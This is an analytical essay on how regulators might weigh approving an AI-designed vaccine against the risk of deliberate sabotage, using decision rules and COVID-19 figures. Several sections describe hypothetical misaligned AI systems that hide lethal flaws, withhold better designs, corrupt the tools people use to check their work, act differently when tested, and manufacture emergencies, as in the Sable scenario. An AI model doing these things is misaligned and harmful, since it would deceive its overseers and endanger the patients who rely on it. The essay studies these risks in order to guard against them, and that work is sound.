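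### When a financial stake is not enough

The C/4R rule limits approvals of products that fail on the outcome the trial measures. A vaccine that prevents illness but causes latent harm would easily pass an efficacy trial. If it had an 80 percent chance of passing, the company in the example would expect to earn $750 million after paying for the trial. Tightening the significance level would do little to stop the company from seeking approval.

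The company's investment is also evidence only of what the company believes. If an AI system designed the vaccine and hid a flaw from the company, the company might invest $50 million in good faith, and the regulator could learn nothing about the flaw from that investment. Repeated losses might eventually expose a designer whose products kept failing, but an epidemic may allow only a few trials.

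Screening by cost fails completely if the person or system with the private information has no money at stake. If a designer can submit candidates for free, C/4R falls to zero, and even a tiny chance of approval makes a useless candidate worth submitting. A designer who doesn't care about profit may not mind an expected loss of $37.5 million, and one who wants the product to cause harm might willingly accept it.

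## What changes when the designer may intend harm?

A designer who wants to hurt people can build a product to pass the regulator's tests, and the hidden flaw can be far deadlier than an accidental side effect. Even a small chance of sabotage can therefore justify a month's delay if further testing has a reasonable chance of finding the flaw. If no test can find it, waiting only adds deaths, and the regulator has to choose between using the product and refusing it. The hardest part is estimating how likely sabotage is, because past products provide almost no evidence about it.

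### AI systems as designers

Sabotage here means deliberately giving a product a harmful flaw and hiding it. A hostile government or a scientist with a grudge could do this. Some researchers worry more about a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. If people came to rely on such an AI for vaccines and drugs, it could be supplying the defense against an epidemic while pursuing goals that the failure of that defense would advance.

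Computers already design parts of vaccines. During the COVID-19 pandemic, University of Washington researchers created SKYCovione, the first computationally designed protein medicine to complete a phase 3 trial, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). In June 2026, University of Cambridge researchers reported on the first human trial of a vaccine whose active ingredient was designed entirely by AI. The 39 volunteers tolerated it well, according to Technology Networks' *AI Vaccine Research Surges as the First AI-Designed Vaccine Enters Trials*, but Geo News' *In a first, 'universal vaccine' designed by AI* (2026) reported that it had only a "modest" effect on their immune systems.

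AI companies want to make such work faster and more common. *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) offers trusted researchers Google DeepMind's latest AI systems for designing vaccines. The company's partner Isomorphic Labs has set up a unit to design countermeasures during outbreaks. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) also promotes AI for developing countermeasures. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) urges the United States to invest in this use of AI.

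In these projects, people still decide what to make and how to test it. The Cambridge algorithm learned from the gene sequences of coronaviruses, and there is no sign that it had goals of its own. The worry is about more general AI systems that might one day run such tools. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine a misaligned AI called Sable. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes a passage in which Sable builds a narrower AI that specializes in biomedicine and follows orders. A design tool that follows orders can therefore still be dangerous if whoever instructs it intends harm.

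### What the regulator can no longer assume

Regulators usually estimate the risk of a new vaccine from the record of earlier ones. The 1976 swine flu vaccine, one of the most notorious, killed fewer than one in a million recipients. But the designers of those earlier vaccines wanted them to work, so the record measures how often they made mistakes. It is of very little use for estimating the risk from a designer who causes harm on purpose.

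A vaccine platform's good safety record is useful evidence when the designer is honest. In June 2026, the nonprofit research organization IAVI announced that it would develop a vaccine against Bundibugyo virus, the cause of an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda (IAVI, 2026). The candidate had protected monkeys, but nobody had tested it in people. It was built on the same platform as a licensed vaccine against another Ebola virus, which is a reason to think an unexpected side effect is less likely. But if a hostile designer altered the new component, the older vaccine's record would be evidence only about the parts that had stayed the same.

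Passing a test also means less if the designer knew the test in advance. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a vaccine has a lethal flaw, and that a good vaccine always passes the safety trial. If the flaw would be accidental and a vaccine with it would have a 10 percent chance of passing, a pass lowers the probability of a flaw from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent. If a saboteur would have designed the flawed vaccine to pass this trial, with a 95 percent chance of success, a pass lowers the probability only to about 0.95 percent.

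Deliberate harm could also affect many more people. Accidental side effects usually harm a small minority of recipients, as with the clotting disorder that followed the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, mainly in women under 50. A saboteur has no reason to keep the harm rare, but would have to delay harm that widespread to get the vaccine through a trial. If a vaccine quickly killed one recipient in ten, more than 2,000 of the 21,700 vaccinated volunteers in a trial the size of Pfizer's would die.

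Switching to another product may not help. Americans worried about the Johnson & Johnson vaccine could get Pfizer's or Moderna's instead. If one AI system had designed all the available vaccines, or had helped several companies with theirs, the alternatives might have the same flaw.

### A rule for suspected sabotage

The earlier comparison between approving and waiting also works for sabotage. It needs four numbers:

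- *q* is the probability that the product is sabotaged.
- *H* is the number of deaths if people use a sabotaged product, minus any deaths from the disease that it prevents.
- *w* is the detection probability, the chance that testing during the wait finds the flaw if it is there.
- *D* is the number of deaths that the delay causes if the product is good.

As before, waiting is better when the expected deaths it prevents outnumber the expected deaths it causes:

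*qwH > (1 − q)D*

Dividing both sides by (1 − *q*) and by *wH* gives the rule:

*q / (1 − q) > D / (wH)*

The left side is the odds of sabotage. The right side is the number of deaths from waiting divided by the number that waiting would be expected to prevent if the product were sabotaged.

The table sets *D* at 53,000, which is Więcek and colleagues' estimate of American deaths from a 30-day delay. The values of *H* and *w* are illustrative. With 200 million recipients, an *H* of 2 million means one death for every 100 people vaccinated, and an *H* of 20 million means one for every ten.

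| Deaths if a sabotaged product is used (*H*) | Detection probability (*w*) | Break-even probability of sabotage (*q*) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 50 percent | 5 percent |
| 20 million | 50 percent | 0.5 percent |
| 2 million | 5 percent | 35 percent |
| 20 million | 5 percent | 5 percent |

Under the assumptions in the table's first row, a regulator should wait a month if sabotage is more than 5 percent likely. If the flaw could kill ten times as many people, a probability of half a percent is enough to justify waiting. But if the possible flaw is the less deadly one and the tests have only a 5 percent chance of finding it, the regulator should approve the product unless sabotage is at least 35 percent likely.

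The first and last rows have the same break-even point because the flaw in the last row is ten times as deadly but also ten times as hard to find. A more capable saboteur might make a flaw both deadlier and harder to find, so greater fear of the designer doesn't automatically strengthen the case for waiting.

*H* has to be net of the lives the vaccine saves, because a sabotaged vaccine might need to work in order to pass its efficacy trial. In the model that Więcek and colleagues used, vaccination prevented about 1.7 million American deaths from COVID-19 by the end of 2021. A sabotaged vaccine that gave the same protection would have to kill about 3.7 million people for *H* to be 2 million, unless another vaccine could have taken its place.

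### How likely are tests to find a flaw?

The detection probability depends on which tests the regulator uses, and the fastest ones may be weak. In *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons*, Feldman and Feldman (2025) tested three computer tools that predict whether two proteins will bind, using 13 well-documented pairs of a viral protein and the human protein it attaches to. The tools missed about 30 to 50 percent of the pairs, although many had been in the tools' training data. None of the tools recognized any of four mutated coronavirus proteins that laboratory experiments had shown to bind.

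The study tested viral proteins, so it doesn't give a value of *w* for vaccines. It also included only proteins that bind, and therefore can't show how often the tools would raise a false alarm. Still, if software misses a third or more of known harmful interactions, a clean result is poor evidence that nobody has hidden a new one. Feldman and Feldman conclude that only experiments can give definitive assurance of safety.

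They nevertheless want regulators to grant AI-designed treatments conditional approval much faster in an emergency, with monitoring after release. That makes sense if the pathogen is the threat and the designer is trying to help. If the designer might be hostile, monitoring could still catch harm that appears within weeks, but it would find latent harm only after most people had taken the treatment.

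### When no test can find the flaw

If *w* is zero, the right side of the rule becomes infinite and waiting is never worthwhile, because a month of tests that can't find the flaw leaves the regulator facing the same decision after up to 53,000 more deaths.

The choice is then between using the product and refusing it permanently. Refusing a good product does more harm than delaying it by a month, because patients never get its benefits. Refusal is better when *q* / (1 − *q*) is greater than *B* / *H*, where *B* is the total number of lives a good product would save.

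One American estimate put the lives saved by COVID-19 vaccination at about 241,000 by the end of June 2021. With that figure for *B*, a regulator should refuse the product if sabotage is more than about 11 percent likely and would kill 2 million people, or more than 1.2 percent likely and would kill 20 million. If *B* is 1.7 million, these thresholds rise to 46 percent and 8 percent. A trustworthy second vaccine would lower *B* because people could take it instead, which would make refusal easier to justify.

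Yudkowsky and Soares think tests and other safeguards would almost certainly fail against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that any channel through which such a system could help people, including a cure, would also let it harm them. They conclude that the only realistic time to stop a hostile superintelligence is before anyone creates it.

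If they are right, *w* is close to zero for that kind of designer, and a drug regulator can do little except refuse its products. But the argument depends on an enormous gap in ability. An AI that was better than people at designing proteins, but unable to predict every experiment they might run, could still make a mistake that a laboratory would catch.

### Hidden harm and withheld quality

A hostile designer could supply a countermeasure that poisons people, or it could deliberately supply a worse one than it could have made. These two kinds of sabotage require different responses.

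Suppose a disease will kill 100,000 people without a vaccine. An AI system could design a vaccine that prevents 95 percent of those deaths, but it deliberately supplies one that prevents 50 percent and has no side effects. A trial would correctly measure the weaker vaccine's effectiveness. The regulator should approve it because it saves 50,000 people. Another 45,000 die because the AI system withheld the better vaccine, but refusing the weaker one would not save them.

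If a designer deliberately makes a countermeasure less effective than it could be, more safety follow-up won't reveal this, because there is no injury to find. The best evidence would be a better product from another designer. A product that works at first and then fails is harder to classify as either harmful or merely less effective than it could be. Even a temporary benefit may leave patients worse off if they could have used the time to find a better treatment.

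### Would a hostile AI give itself away?

In July 2025 several researchers debated whether a misaligned AI could withhold defenses without people noticing. They were discussing *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of its endings, a powerful AI called Consensus-1 kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives the leading AI almost unlimited power while everyone else's defenses hardly improve. He argued that technology advanced enough to cure cancer and aging by 2029, as the scenario expects, should help the defenders too. He suggested that cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, early warnings to infected people by three, and even a crude boost to the immune system by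 1.5. Together these would reduce transmission about 18-fold, which he thought would stop even measles. Even if these measures didn't fully work, he argued, a high chance that an attack would partly fail could deter an AI from trying.

Buterin's case holds only if the leading AI does not control all the local authorities that run these defenses, cannot hack and disable the defenses at once, and does not control information so completely that nobody wants to build them. He called his arguments speculative.

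Some of Buterin's defenses would be fairly safe even if a hostile AI designed them. A bad air filter, for example, mostly gives people less protection than they expect. But he also imagined a wearable device that could make medicines and inject them as soon as the wearer encountered a new infection. A hostile designer could do far more damage with that device, and there would be no time to test each new medicine in a trial.

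Kokotajlo (2025) posted his replies the next day in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. In the discussion that followed, Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that all the best AIs in the scenario belong to one coalition. Those AIs would have to develop the defensive technology, and they could fail to produce whatever would stop a takeover, or "produce poor versions." He added that having many AI companies might not solve this, because they would all train their systems with similar methods and data. Kokotajlo agreed that defenses could work if a friendly AI of similar ability existed. But if all the most advanced AIs were misaligned, he expected them to sabotage the defenses whenever that served their plans.

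Tom Davidson, who also studies the risks of advanced AI, thought that withholding ideas could expose a misaligned AI. In the test he proposed, a company's employees ask their AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects, and human experts separately write their own list. If the experts think of an excellent idea that the AI left out, that is some evidence that the AI is holding back. The company could then train it not to do this, which might also remove some of its misalignment.

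Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what it meant if an AI left out a defensive idea. He said a company worried about the concentration of power would improve its corporate governance and lobby to make such governance mandatory. OpenAI hasn't done this, he argued, yet the public hasn't concluded that it has bad intentions, because people don't agree that it obviously should. Similarly, an AI could run many impressive defensive projects and neglect only the few that threatened its plans.

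Lukas Finnveden, another participant, replied that OpenAI would probably change if the US government and most of civil society demanded it. He thought a company had similar power over its own AI, so its employees could have a substantial effect if they all wanted better defenses. Kokotajlo agreed for a company that distrusted its AI, but he had been imagining one whose leaders trusted it and ignored a few suspicious employees. Davidson conceded that a company probably wouldn't make the effort his test required, and that it was unclear how much the test would help.

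By the end, the main question was whether the people in charge would be suspicious enough to look. Davidson's comparison also works only for ideas that human experts can think of. If an AI knows of a vaccine design far beyond human science, no one will be surprised when it leaves that design off the list.

People also neglect useful defenses for ordinary reasons. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-caused psychosis before such psychosis appeared. He meant this as a reason to doubt that defenses will keep up, but it also shows why a missing defense is weak evidence of sabotage. If a disease has no good vaccine, a regulator will usually be right to blame cost, difficulty or lack of interest.

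Injured patients or a laboratory experiment can reveal a hidden harmful flaw directly, whereas someone who suspects that a designer withheld quality has to show that a better product was possible. This might lead a cautious AI to prefer withholding. But another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, argued that a superintelligence could also corrupt any tools it gave people for checking its work. He was sure it would succeed, and that certainty is hard to justify for less capable systems. Still, people are less likely to detect harm if the designer of a vaccine also designs or runs its safety tests.

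### When the designer causes the emergency

The rule has so far assumed that the designer can't affect *D*. But a designer who can start an epidemic, make one worse, or hold back competing treatments can raise *D*, the harm from waiting. If *D* rises tenfold, from 53,000 to 530,000, the break-even probability in the table's first row rises from 5 percent to 35 percent. The regulator will then accept a product from a designer who seems much less trustworthy.

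The Sable story describes such an emergency. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI Sable secretly uses its biomedicine AI to design a virus, which spreads from a laboratory in San Francisco. The infection feels like a mild cold, but about a month later people develop some of 12 types of cancer. Existing drugs are scarce and treat only eight of the 12. People turn to Sable-mini, a smaller version of Sable, which can propose a personal cure after studying a patient's genome for an hour. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of the world's population is dead, and a year later the cancers return.

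In the guide's account, Sable wants a disease that lets it choose whom to save while it still needs human workers. It gains from the treatments because people who depend on them devote every available AI chip in the world to running Sable-mini. Robots replace the workers who die. The story combines a manufactured emergency with cures that don't last and may be worse than Sable could have made them. The treatments need not contain a hidden poison, although people sometimes summarize this as a story about a poisoned cure.

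A regulator in that world would find it very hard to refuse treatment. A tenth of the US population in six months is about 33 million people, or 5.5 million a month. Suppose a month's delay in approving a good cure led to that many additional deaths, a sabotaged cure would kill 20 million people, and the tests had an even chance of finding the flaw. Waiting would then be better only if sabotage was more than about 35 percent likely, compared with 0.5 percent in an epidemic like COVID-19. Personal cures would also be hard to test, because a trial can evaluate the method that produces them but can't try each patient's version on other people first.

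However, the emergency can be evidence about the designer, which would change *q* as well as *D*. Suppose the regulator first thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the designer is hostile. Investigators then find signs that the designer was involved in the outbreak, and these signs are 50 times as likely if the designer is hostile as if it is honest. The probability of hostility rises to about 34 percent. That would be far above the level that justifies waiting in an epidemic like COVID-19, but just below it in the cancer example.

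Strong evidence of this kind could be hard to get. In the story, the authorities arrest a researcher who claims his AI suggested making a beneficial virus, but the logs show it repeatedly warned him against the plan. That evidence points to him, not to Sable. Having a product ready early would not prove much either. Scientists had a Bundibugyo vaccine candidate that worked in monkeys before the 2026 epidemic, because they study dangerous viruses to prepare for them. If regulators treated preparation as a sign of guilt, they would suspect the people most likely to have a useful vaccine.

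The scenario also isn't evidence of how likely such an attack is. Yudkowsky and Soares describe its details as illustrations and present only the ending, in which humanity loses, as a prediction. They chose an especially slow and comprehensible story from several plausible ones, as they explain in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* (If Anyone Builds It). The scenario is most useful for showing that the designer may have influenced the size of *D*, which regulators ordinarily take as given.

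### What is known about the probability of sabotage?

No AI-designed vaccine or drug discussed here shows any sign of sabotage, but there are too few of them to estimate *q* well. By a standard statistical rule, if an event has not happened in *n* independent attempts, its probability is probably below about 3/*n*. After 100 AI-designed products without sabotage, *q* could still be as high as 3 percent. It would take about 600 such products to lower that limit to 0.5 percent, the break-even probability for a flaw that kills 20 million people. Even 600 wouldn't be reassuring if a hostile designer would wait for a large enough emergency before causing harm.

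The Cambridge trial provides even less evidence. It had 39 volunteers and no serious side effects, so it rules out only harms that affect more than about 7 percent of recipients during the trial. It also tested only one vaccine from one specialized algorithm, so it can't show what a more general AI system would do.

Reports from 2026 show more about what AI can do, and what people can get it to do, than about what it would do unprompted. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks*, from August 2026, describes recent reporting on chatbots that users manipulated into explaining how to make deadly biological weapons, and on Stanford researchers who used AI to create new viruses that infect and kill bacteria. The chatbots' failure to refuse a malicious person makes sabotage by people more likely, but the chatbots did not act on their own initiative. The Stanford work shows that AI can help design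 working biological products, an ability an AI would need to sabotage one successfully.

Researchers could try to measure *q* more directly by giving an AI many simulated design tasks and checking how often it hides a flaw. If it hid none in 1,000 tasks, the same statistical rule would give an upper limit of 0.3 percent. But this assumes that the checkers would recognize every flaw and that the AI behaves the same way when a real product is at stake. The second assumption is doubtful for an AI that can tell when people are testing it. Yudkowsky and Soares have Sable shape its answers to influence its own retraining. They compare this to a cruder attempt by Anthropic's AI model Claude in 2024, in a passage that AI in Context quotes.

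A bad result would be hard to interpret too. If the AI hid a flaw in five of the 1,000 tasks, that wouldn't mean a real vaccine had a 0.5 percent chance of being sabotaged, because people would choose among several designs, manufacture and test the vaccine, and might stop using that AI altogether. The result would still be alarming, because it would show that the system could sabotage its work and sometimes did. A regulator could reasonably demand much stronger evidence for anything the system had designed.

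Yudkowsky and Soares have theoretical reasons for expecting much higher probabilities for very capable systems. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, their book argues that an AI's preferences will differ at least slightly from what people intended, and that small differences are enough to make it prefer a world without people. If that is true of a future superintelligence, *q* could be close to 1 whenever sabotage would help it. That wouldn't mean *q* is high for today's protein-design tools, which have no apparent preference about whether people live.

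David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Axios that AI can't avoid the need for physical checks, and that he hopes laboratories won't let AI systems "do arbitrary things that nobody understands." He was talking about biological weapons, but his point gives some reason for optimism about vaccines too, because people have to manufacture them and can decline to make one they don't understand. They may be less willing to decline when thousands of people are dying each day.

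### Would tiny probabilities block every product?

Nobody can prove that a product is free of sabotage. If a flaw could kill millions of people, it might seem that even a very small suspicion would justify waiting, and that regulators would then never approve anything.

The rule doesn't give this result with the numbers used so far. Suppose the chance of sabotage is one in 10,000, a sabotaged vaccine would kill 20 million people, and the tests have an even chance of finding the flaw. Waiting a month would then prevent 1,000 expected deaths and cause about 53,000. Even if the flaw would kill all 200 million recipients, waiting would be better only if the chance of sabotage were more than about one in 1,900.

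The argument is harder to answer if sabotage could cause human extinction and *H* includes everyone who would otherwise have been born. *H* could be so large that even a one-in-a-billion chance of sabotage would outweigh any ordinary epidemic. But if the disease might be an engineered weapon, holding back a good vaccine could also carry a tiny chance of extinction. The regulator would have to compare two tiny probabilities without good evidence for either, so the calculation would no longer give useful guidance.

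The rule is also hard to apply, because no existing evidence can reliably distinguish a *q* of 1 percent from one of 0.1 percent. For a flaw that kills 20 million people, the regulator should wait at the first value and approve at the second. A regulator can at least ask for reasons specific to this product, such as a designer that has hidden information before or a component whose purpose nobody can explain. A general feeling that AI might be dangerous applies equally to every AI-designed product. If regulators delayed every such product by a month because of it, they would cause the full harm of delay each time, usually by holding back a perfectly good product.

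### Do human designers deserve the same suspicion?

The same formula applies whether the designer is a person, a company or an AI system. A scientist working for a hostile government could be more likely to sabotage a vaccine than a simple algorithm whose code anyone can inspect. It would be unreasonable to approve the scientist's vaccine without scrutiny and delay the algorithm's merely because the scientist is human.

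But *q* is probably low for most human designers. A company that wants profit may exaggerate how well its vaccine works, but it gains nothing from killing its customers. Developing a vaccine takes many people, any of whom might notice a deliberate flaw and report it. They could go to prison for sabotaging it, and they and their families may need the vaccine themselves. A misaligned AI might have none of these reasons for restraint. It can't catch the disease, and if it did most of the design work, there might be few people who understood the product well enough to notice a flaw.

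AI systems can also be easier to investigate than people. Developers can run the same system thousands of times, change one detail of its instructions and compare the results, which they can't do with a scientist. If they find a problem, they may be able to retrain the system. But a problem they miss will be in every copy, which spreads the damage. A hostile employee usually works at one company, while copies of the same AI could be designing vaccines, checking safety data and advising regulators at the same time.

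## What choices lie between approving for everyone and waiting?

Instead of vaccinating everyone now or nobody for a month, a regulator can start with the people most likely to die of the disease, so that a hidden flaw would affect fewer people. Companies can run trials and build factories at the same time, which shortens the delay without weakening the evidence. Governments can pay for products from several designers, keep a simpler product in reserve, or slow the epidemic so that fewer people die during each day of testing. Each option changes one or two of the numbers used to compare approving with waiting, and each has drawbacks.

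### Vaccinating the people at highest risk first

Staged release limits how many people are exposed at first. If 10 million people receive a vaccine in the first stage instead of 200 million, a flaw that appears during that stage harms one-twentieth as many. The remaining benefit depends on how many of the pandemic's deaths would have occurred among those 10 million.

COVID-19 deaths were concentrated among the old. *Race, Ethnicity, and Age Trends in Persons Who Died from COVID-19* (Gold, Rossen and colleagues, 2020) reports that people aged 65 and over accounted for 78 percent of American deaths from May to August 2020. Figures in *Variation in racial/ethnic disparities in COVID-19 mortality by age* imply that people aged 75 and over accounted for 59 percent of deaths up to July. In early December, about 27 percent of deaths were among the 1.4 million nursing home residents.

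| Who goes first | Number of people | Exposure compared with 200 million | Share of US COVID-19 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing home residents | 1.4 million | Less than 1 percent | About 27 percent |
| The 10 million at highest risk | 10 million | 5 percent | About 40 to 50 percent |
| Everyone 75 and over | 23 million | 12 percent | 59 percent |
| Everyone 65 and over | 56 million | 28 percent | 78 percent |

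The second row is a rough estimate. After nursing home residents are included, 8.6 million of the 10 million places would remain, enough for about two-fifths of other Americans over 75. If officials chose those people at random, the full 10 million would account for about 40 percent of deaths, and the share would be higher if the oldest went first. This pattern is specific to this disease. If a disease killed young and old equally, the first 10 million of 200 million people would account for only 5 percent of deaths.

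The next table compares staged release with approving the vaccine for everyone and with waiting a month. As in an earlier example, a harmful vaccine kills one in 1,000 recipients, and delaying a good one by a month for everyone leads to 53,000 deaths. Vaccinating the first 10 million people without delay prevents 40 percent of those deaths, and a month of either use or testing is certain to reveal whether the vaccine is harmful.

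| Probability that the vaccine is harmful | Expected deaths: everyone now | Expected deaths: 10 million first | Expected deaths: everyone waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 10,000 | 31,000 | 50,000 |
| 25 percent | 50,000 | 26,000 | 40,000 |
| 75 percent | 150,000 | 15,000 | 13,000 |

Staged release is the best of the three options when the probability that the vaccine is harmful is between about 14 and 68 percent. If a harmful vaccine would kill one in 100, the range is about 2 to 17 percent. Below these ranges, withholding the vaccine from most people causes more deaths than it prevents.

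Limiting how many people are vaccinated at first causes much less delay when doses are scarce. If American vaccination had started 30 days earlier, by one estimate there would have been enough doses for about 12 million people by January 1. Limiting the first month to 10 million people would have held back very few doses. US officials vaccinated in stages anyway, beginning with health workers and residents of long-term care facilities, according to *Evaluation of the United States COVID-19 vaccine allocation strategy*. They could have made each later stage depend on safety results from the one before, with little extra delay in the first weeks.

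### When staged release fails

Staged release doesn't help if the stages end before the harm appears. If a flaw takes a year to appear and officials widen the campaign every month, the number exposed is 200 million again. A first stage lasting a year would solve this, but most people would spend that year unprotected. A hostile designer who knew the schedule could choose a flaw that appears only after the stages end.

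The first group may also be the wrong one for finding a flaw. The clotting disorder that followed the Johnson & Johnson vaccine mainly affected women under 50, so a first stage in nursing homes probably wouldn't have revealed it. Officials could add a random sample of younger volunteers to each stage, but those volunteers would face the risks with less to gain.

The vaccine may also work less well in older people. *Model-informed COVID-19 vaccine prioritization strategies by age and serostatus* (Bubar, Reinholt and colleagues, 2021) modeled a vaccine whose efficacy fell from 90 percent in people under 60 to 50 percent in people over 80. Vaccinating people over 60 first still prevented the most deaths when the virus was spreading quickly, because their risk of dying was much higher.

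The main objection to vaccinating nursing home residents first is that it would be unfair to them. They would face an uncertain vaccine partly for the benefit of everyone who came later, and some could not consent for themselves. But they would also gain the most from it, which makes this easier to defend than testing the vaccine on people with little to gain.

Age limits can also be unfair to the people they leave out. Up to July 2020, 73 percent of white Americans who died of COVID-19 were 75 or over, compared with 46 percent of Black and 39 percent of Hispanic Americans. A first stage for everyone 75 or over would have missed most of the Black and Hispanic people at risk of dying. Choosing people by their estimated risk of death would be fairer than an age limit, but slower to organize.

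### Partial approval that adapts to evidence

In *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval* (2007), the economist Charles Manski proposes a more general form of staged release for ordinary drugs. The FDA would let companies sell a limited quantity of a new drug while its final trial is still running, and would raise or lower the limit as results came in. Manski also wants final trials to last long enough to measure what patients care about, such as survival, instead of substitutes such as cholesterol levels. He expects companies and patients to accept longer trials if some sales can begin early.

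His rule for setting the limit needs no probability that the drug is good. It uses only the best and worst results that the evidence still allows, and chooses the share of patients that minimizes the largest possible regret. Regret here means the loss compared with what a fully informed regulator would have achieved. When the old treatment's results are known, the rule is:

*share who get the new drug = (best case for new drug − result of old treatment) / (best case for new drug − worst case for new drug)*

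In Manski's example, patients on the old treatment live for an average of 3.5 of the next five years. Nothing is known about the new drug, so its average could be anywhere from zero to five years. The rule gives the new drug to (5 − 3.5) / 5, or 30 percent, of patients. Each year's deaths narrow the range. The share of patients given the new drug falls to 28 percent after one year, then rises to 35, 50 and 98 percent, and reaches 100 percent in the fifth year, when the average turns out to be 4.3 years.

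For the vaccine that might kill one in 1,000, the largest possible loss is 200,000 deaths from using it and 53,000 from a month's delay. If everyone has the same risk, a regulator following Manski's rule vaccinates 53,000 / 253,000, or 21 percent, of people. That share equals the vaccine's break-even probability, which is the chance of harm below which a regulator who minimizes expected deaths approves it for everyone. Manski's regulator vaccinates 21 percent of people whatever the chance of harm is, as long as both outcomes remain possible.

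Manski's rule is useful when nobody can estimate the probability of harm, as with sabotage. But if good evidence puts that probability at 0.1 percent, following the rule would leave 79 percent of people waiting and lead to about 42,000 avoidable deaths. The result also depends on the worst case officials consider possible. If that is one death in 100 recipients, officials would vaccinate less than 3 percent of people under the rule.

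When a regulator doesn't yet know whether a drug is beneficial or harmful, partial approval limits the damage from being wrong either way. This answers the blog Healthcare Economist's objection that it is hard to justify limiting a beneficial drug or selling a harmful one. The blog also objects that longer trials would make drug development even more expensive, which is harder to answer.

Manski also considers the objection that similar patients would get different treatment. He replies that each starts with the same chance of getting the drug, as in a draft lottery. However, his version for the FDA would only cap total sales, so who received the drug would depend on doctors, insurers and prices. That would weaken his defense, because people with better insurance might get the drug first.

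Early sales also give the company money before its final trial ends. Xu, Lopomo and colleagues (2025) treat this as an advantage in *Conditional and Lenient Drug Approvals*, because a company can then have reason to run a confirmatory trial it would otherwise skip. In their model, a regulator should sometimes approve a drug early for only some patients, even when the drug is not very promising. But early sales also weaken the screening described earlier. For the company with a useless product and a $50 million trial, $40 million from early sales would turn an average loss of $37.5 million into a gain of $2.5 million.

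### Doing the work in parallel

Governments can shorten the wait between approval and large-scale vaccination, without weakening the evidence required for approval, by paying companies to build large factories while a vaccine is still in trials. Companies usually build them only after the trials succeed, which leads to a wait of at least six months, according to *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021). Building during the trials removes much of that wait.

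Castillo and colleagues estimated that factories able to make 3 billion courses of COVID-19 vaccine a year were worth $17.4 trillion to the world over two years. They assumed that half the capacity would be ready in January 2021 and half in April. Having all of it ready in January would have added $1.3 trillion. These figures are based on an estimate that the pandemic caused $1 trillion of harm a month, including lost income, education and health, so they can't be compared directly with the counts of deaths. Castillo and colleagues also assumed that the vaccines would work.

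Athey, Castillo and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics* that having all the factories ready three months sooner was worth about $3 trillion. Companies had little reason to hurry on their own because they received a fixed price of $6 to $40 per course, no matter when the doses arrived.

The drawback is that most of the early factories may be useless. *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021) estimates that even the most promising COVID-19 vaccine candidates had less than a 29 percent chance of success. The US program Operation Warp Speed spent $18 billion on six candidates, while Ahuja and colleagues used their model to recommend spending more than three times as much on 27. That spending is still small compared with the harm from a few months of a pandemic, but someone has to provide the money in time.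 *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19* reports that COVAX, an international program to share vaccines, needed $6.4 billion for manufacturing and related preparation by the end of 2020 and did not get it.

Paying in advance can also attract companies with poor products. Athey and colleagues suggest that governments pay about 85 percent of the cost of a factory and offer a bonus price if the vaccine succeeds. For a company with a 20 percent chance of success to break even, the bonus must be five times what the company put in. With that bonus, a company whose useless product had a 2.5 percent chance of passing would recover only an eighth of its money on average, so the design would still partly deter such companies.

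Larger safety trials can also start earlier, as they could have in the spring of 2020. More volunteers would receive candidates that later prove inferior, but the regulator could decide sooner, or on the same date with a longer safety record. Starting early is one of the few ways to look for latent harm without delaying access for everyone. If 1,000 volunteers receive a vaccine a year before the public does, a flaw that injures one in 100 people within that year will probably appear in about ten of them. That head start is possible only if a suitable vaccine exists before the epidemic, and the trial record is weak evidence of safety if an untrustworthy designer can change the final version.

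### Using several designers

A second product lowers the probability that every available product is bad. Suppose each of two vaccines has a 5 percent chance of a serious flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both are seriously flawed is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. If the designers share a tool, data or component that could be faulty, that chance can be as high as 5 percent.

Even a small shared risk removes most of the benefit of using two vaccines. If 2 percentage points of each vaccine's risk come from a common flaw and the rest is independent, the chance that both are bad is about 2.1 percent, more than eight times what it would be if the risks were fully independent.

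Ahuja and colleagues used this idea to choose which COVID-19 vaccine candidates a government should fund. In their model, a candidate can fail because no vaccine works against the disease, because its technology doesn't work, because its subtype of that technology doesn't work, or because of its own defects. Two late-stage candidates made from inactivated virus have a 43 percent chance of producing at least one success. Replacing one of them with an equally promising candidate based on a different technology raises the chance to 48 percent. Even with 20 candidates, the chance is only 87 percent, because the model includes a 10 percent chance that no vaccine would work.

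These are failures to produce a working vaccine, which trials usually reveal. Software tools may also share errors. The three protein-binding tools that Feldman and Feldman tested all missed the same three of the 13 known pairs, or 23 percent. If their errors were independent, all three would miss a given pair only about 5.5 percent of the time. The overlap isn't surprising, because one tool was a modified version of another and the third used structures predicted by the original program. Thirteen pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but a regulator shouldn't count such tools as three separate checks.

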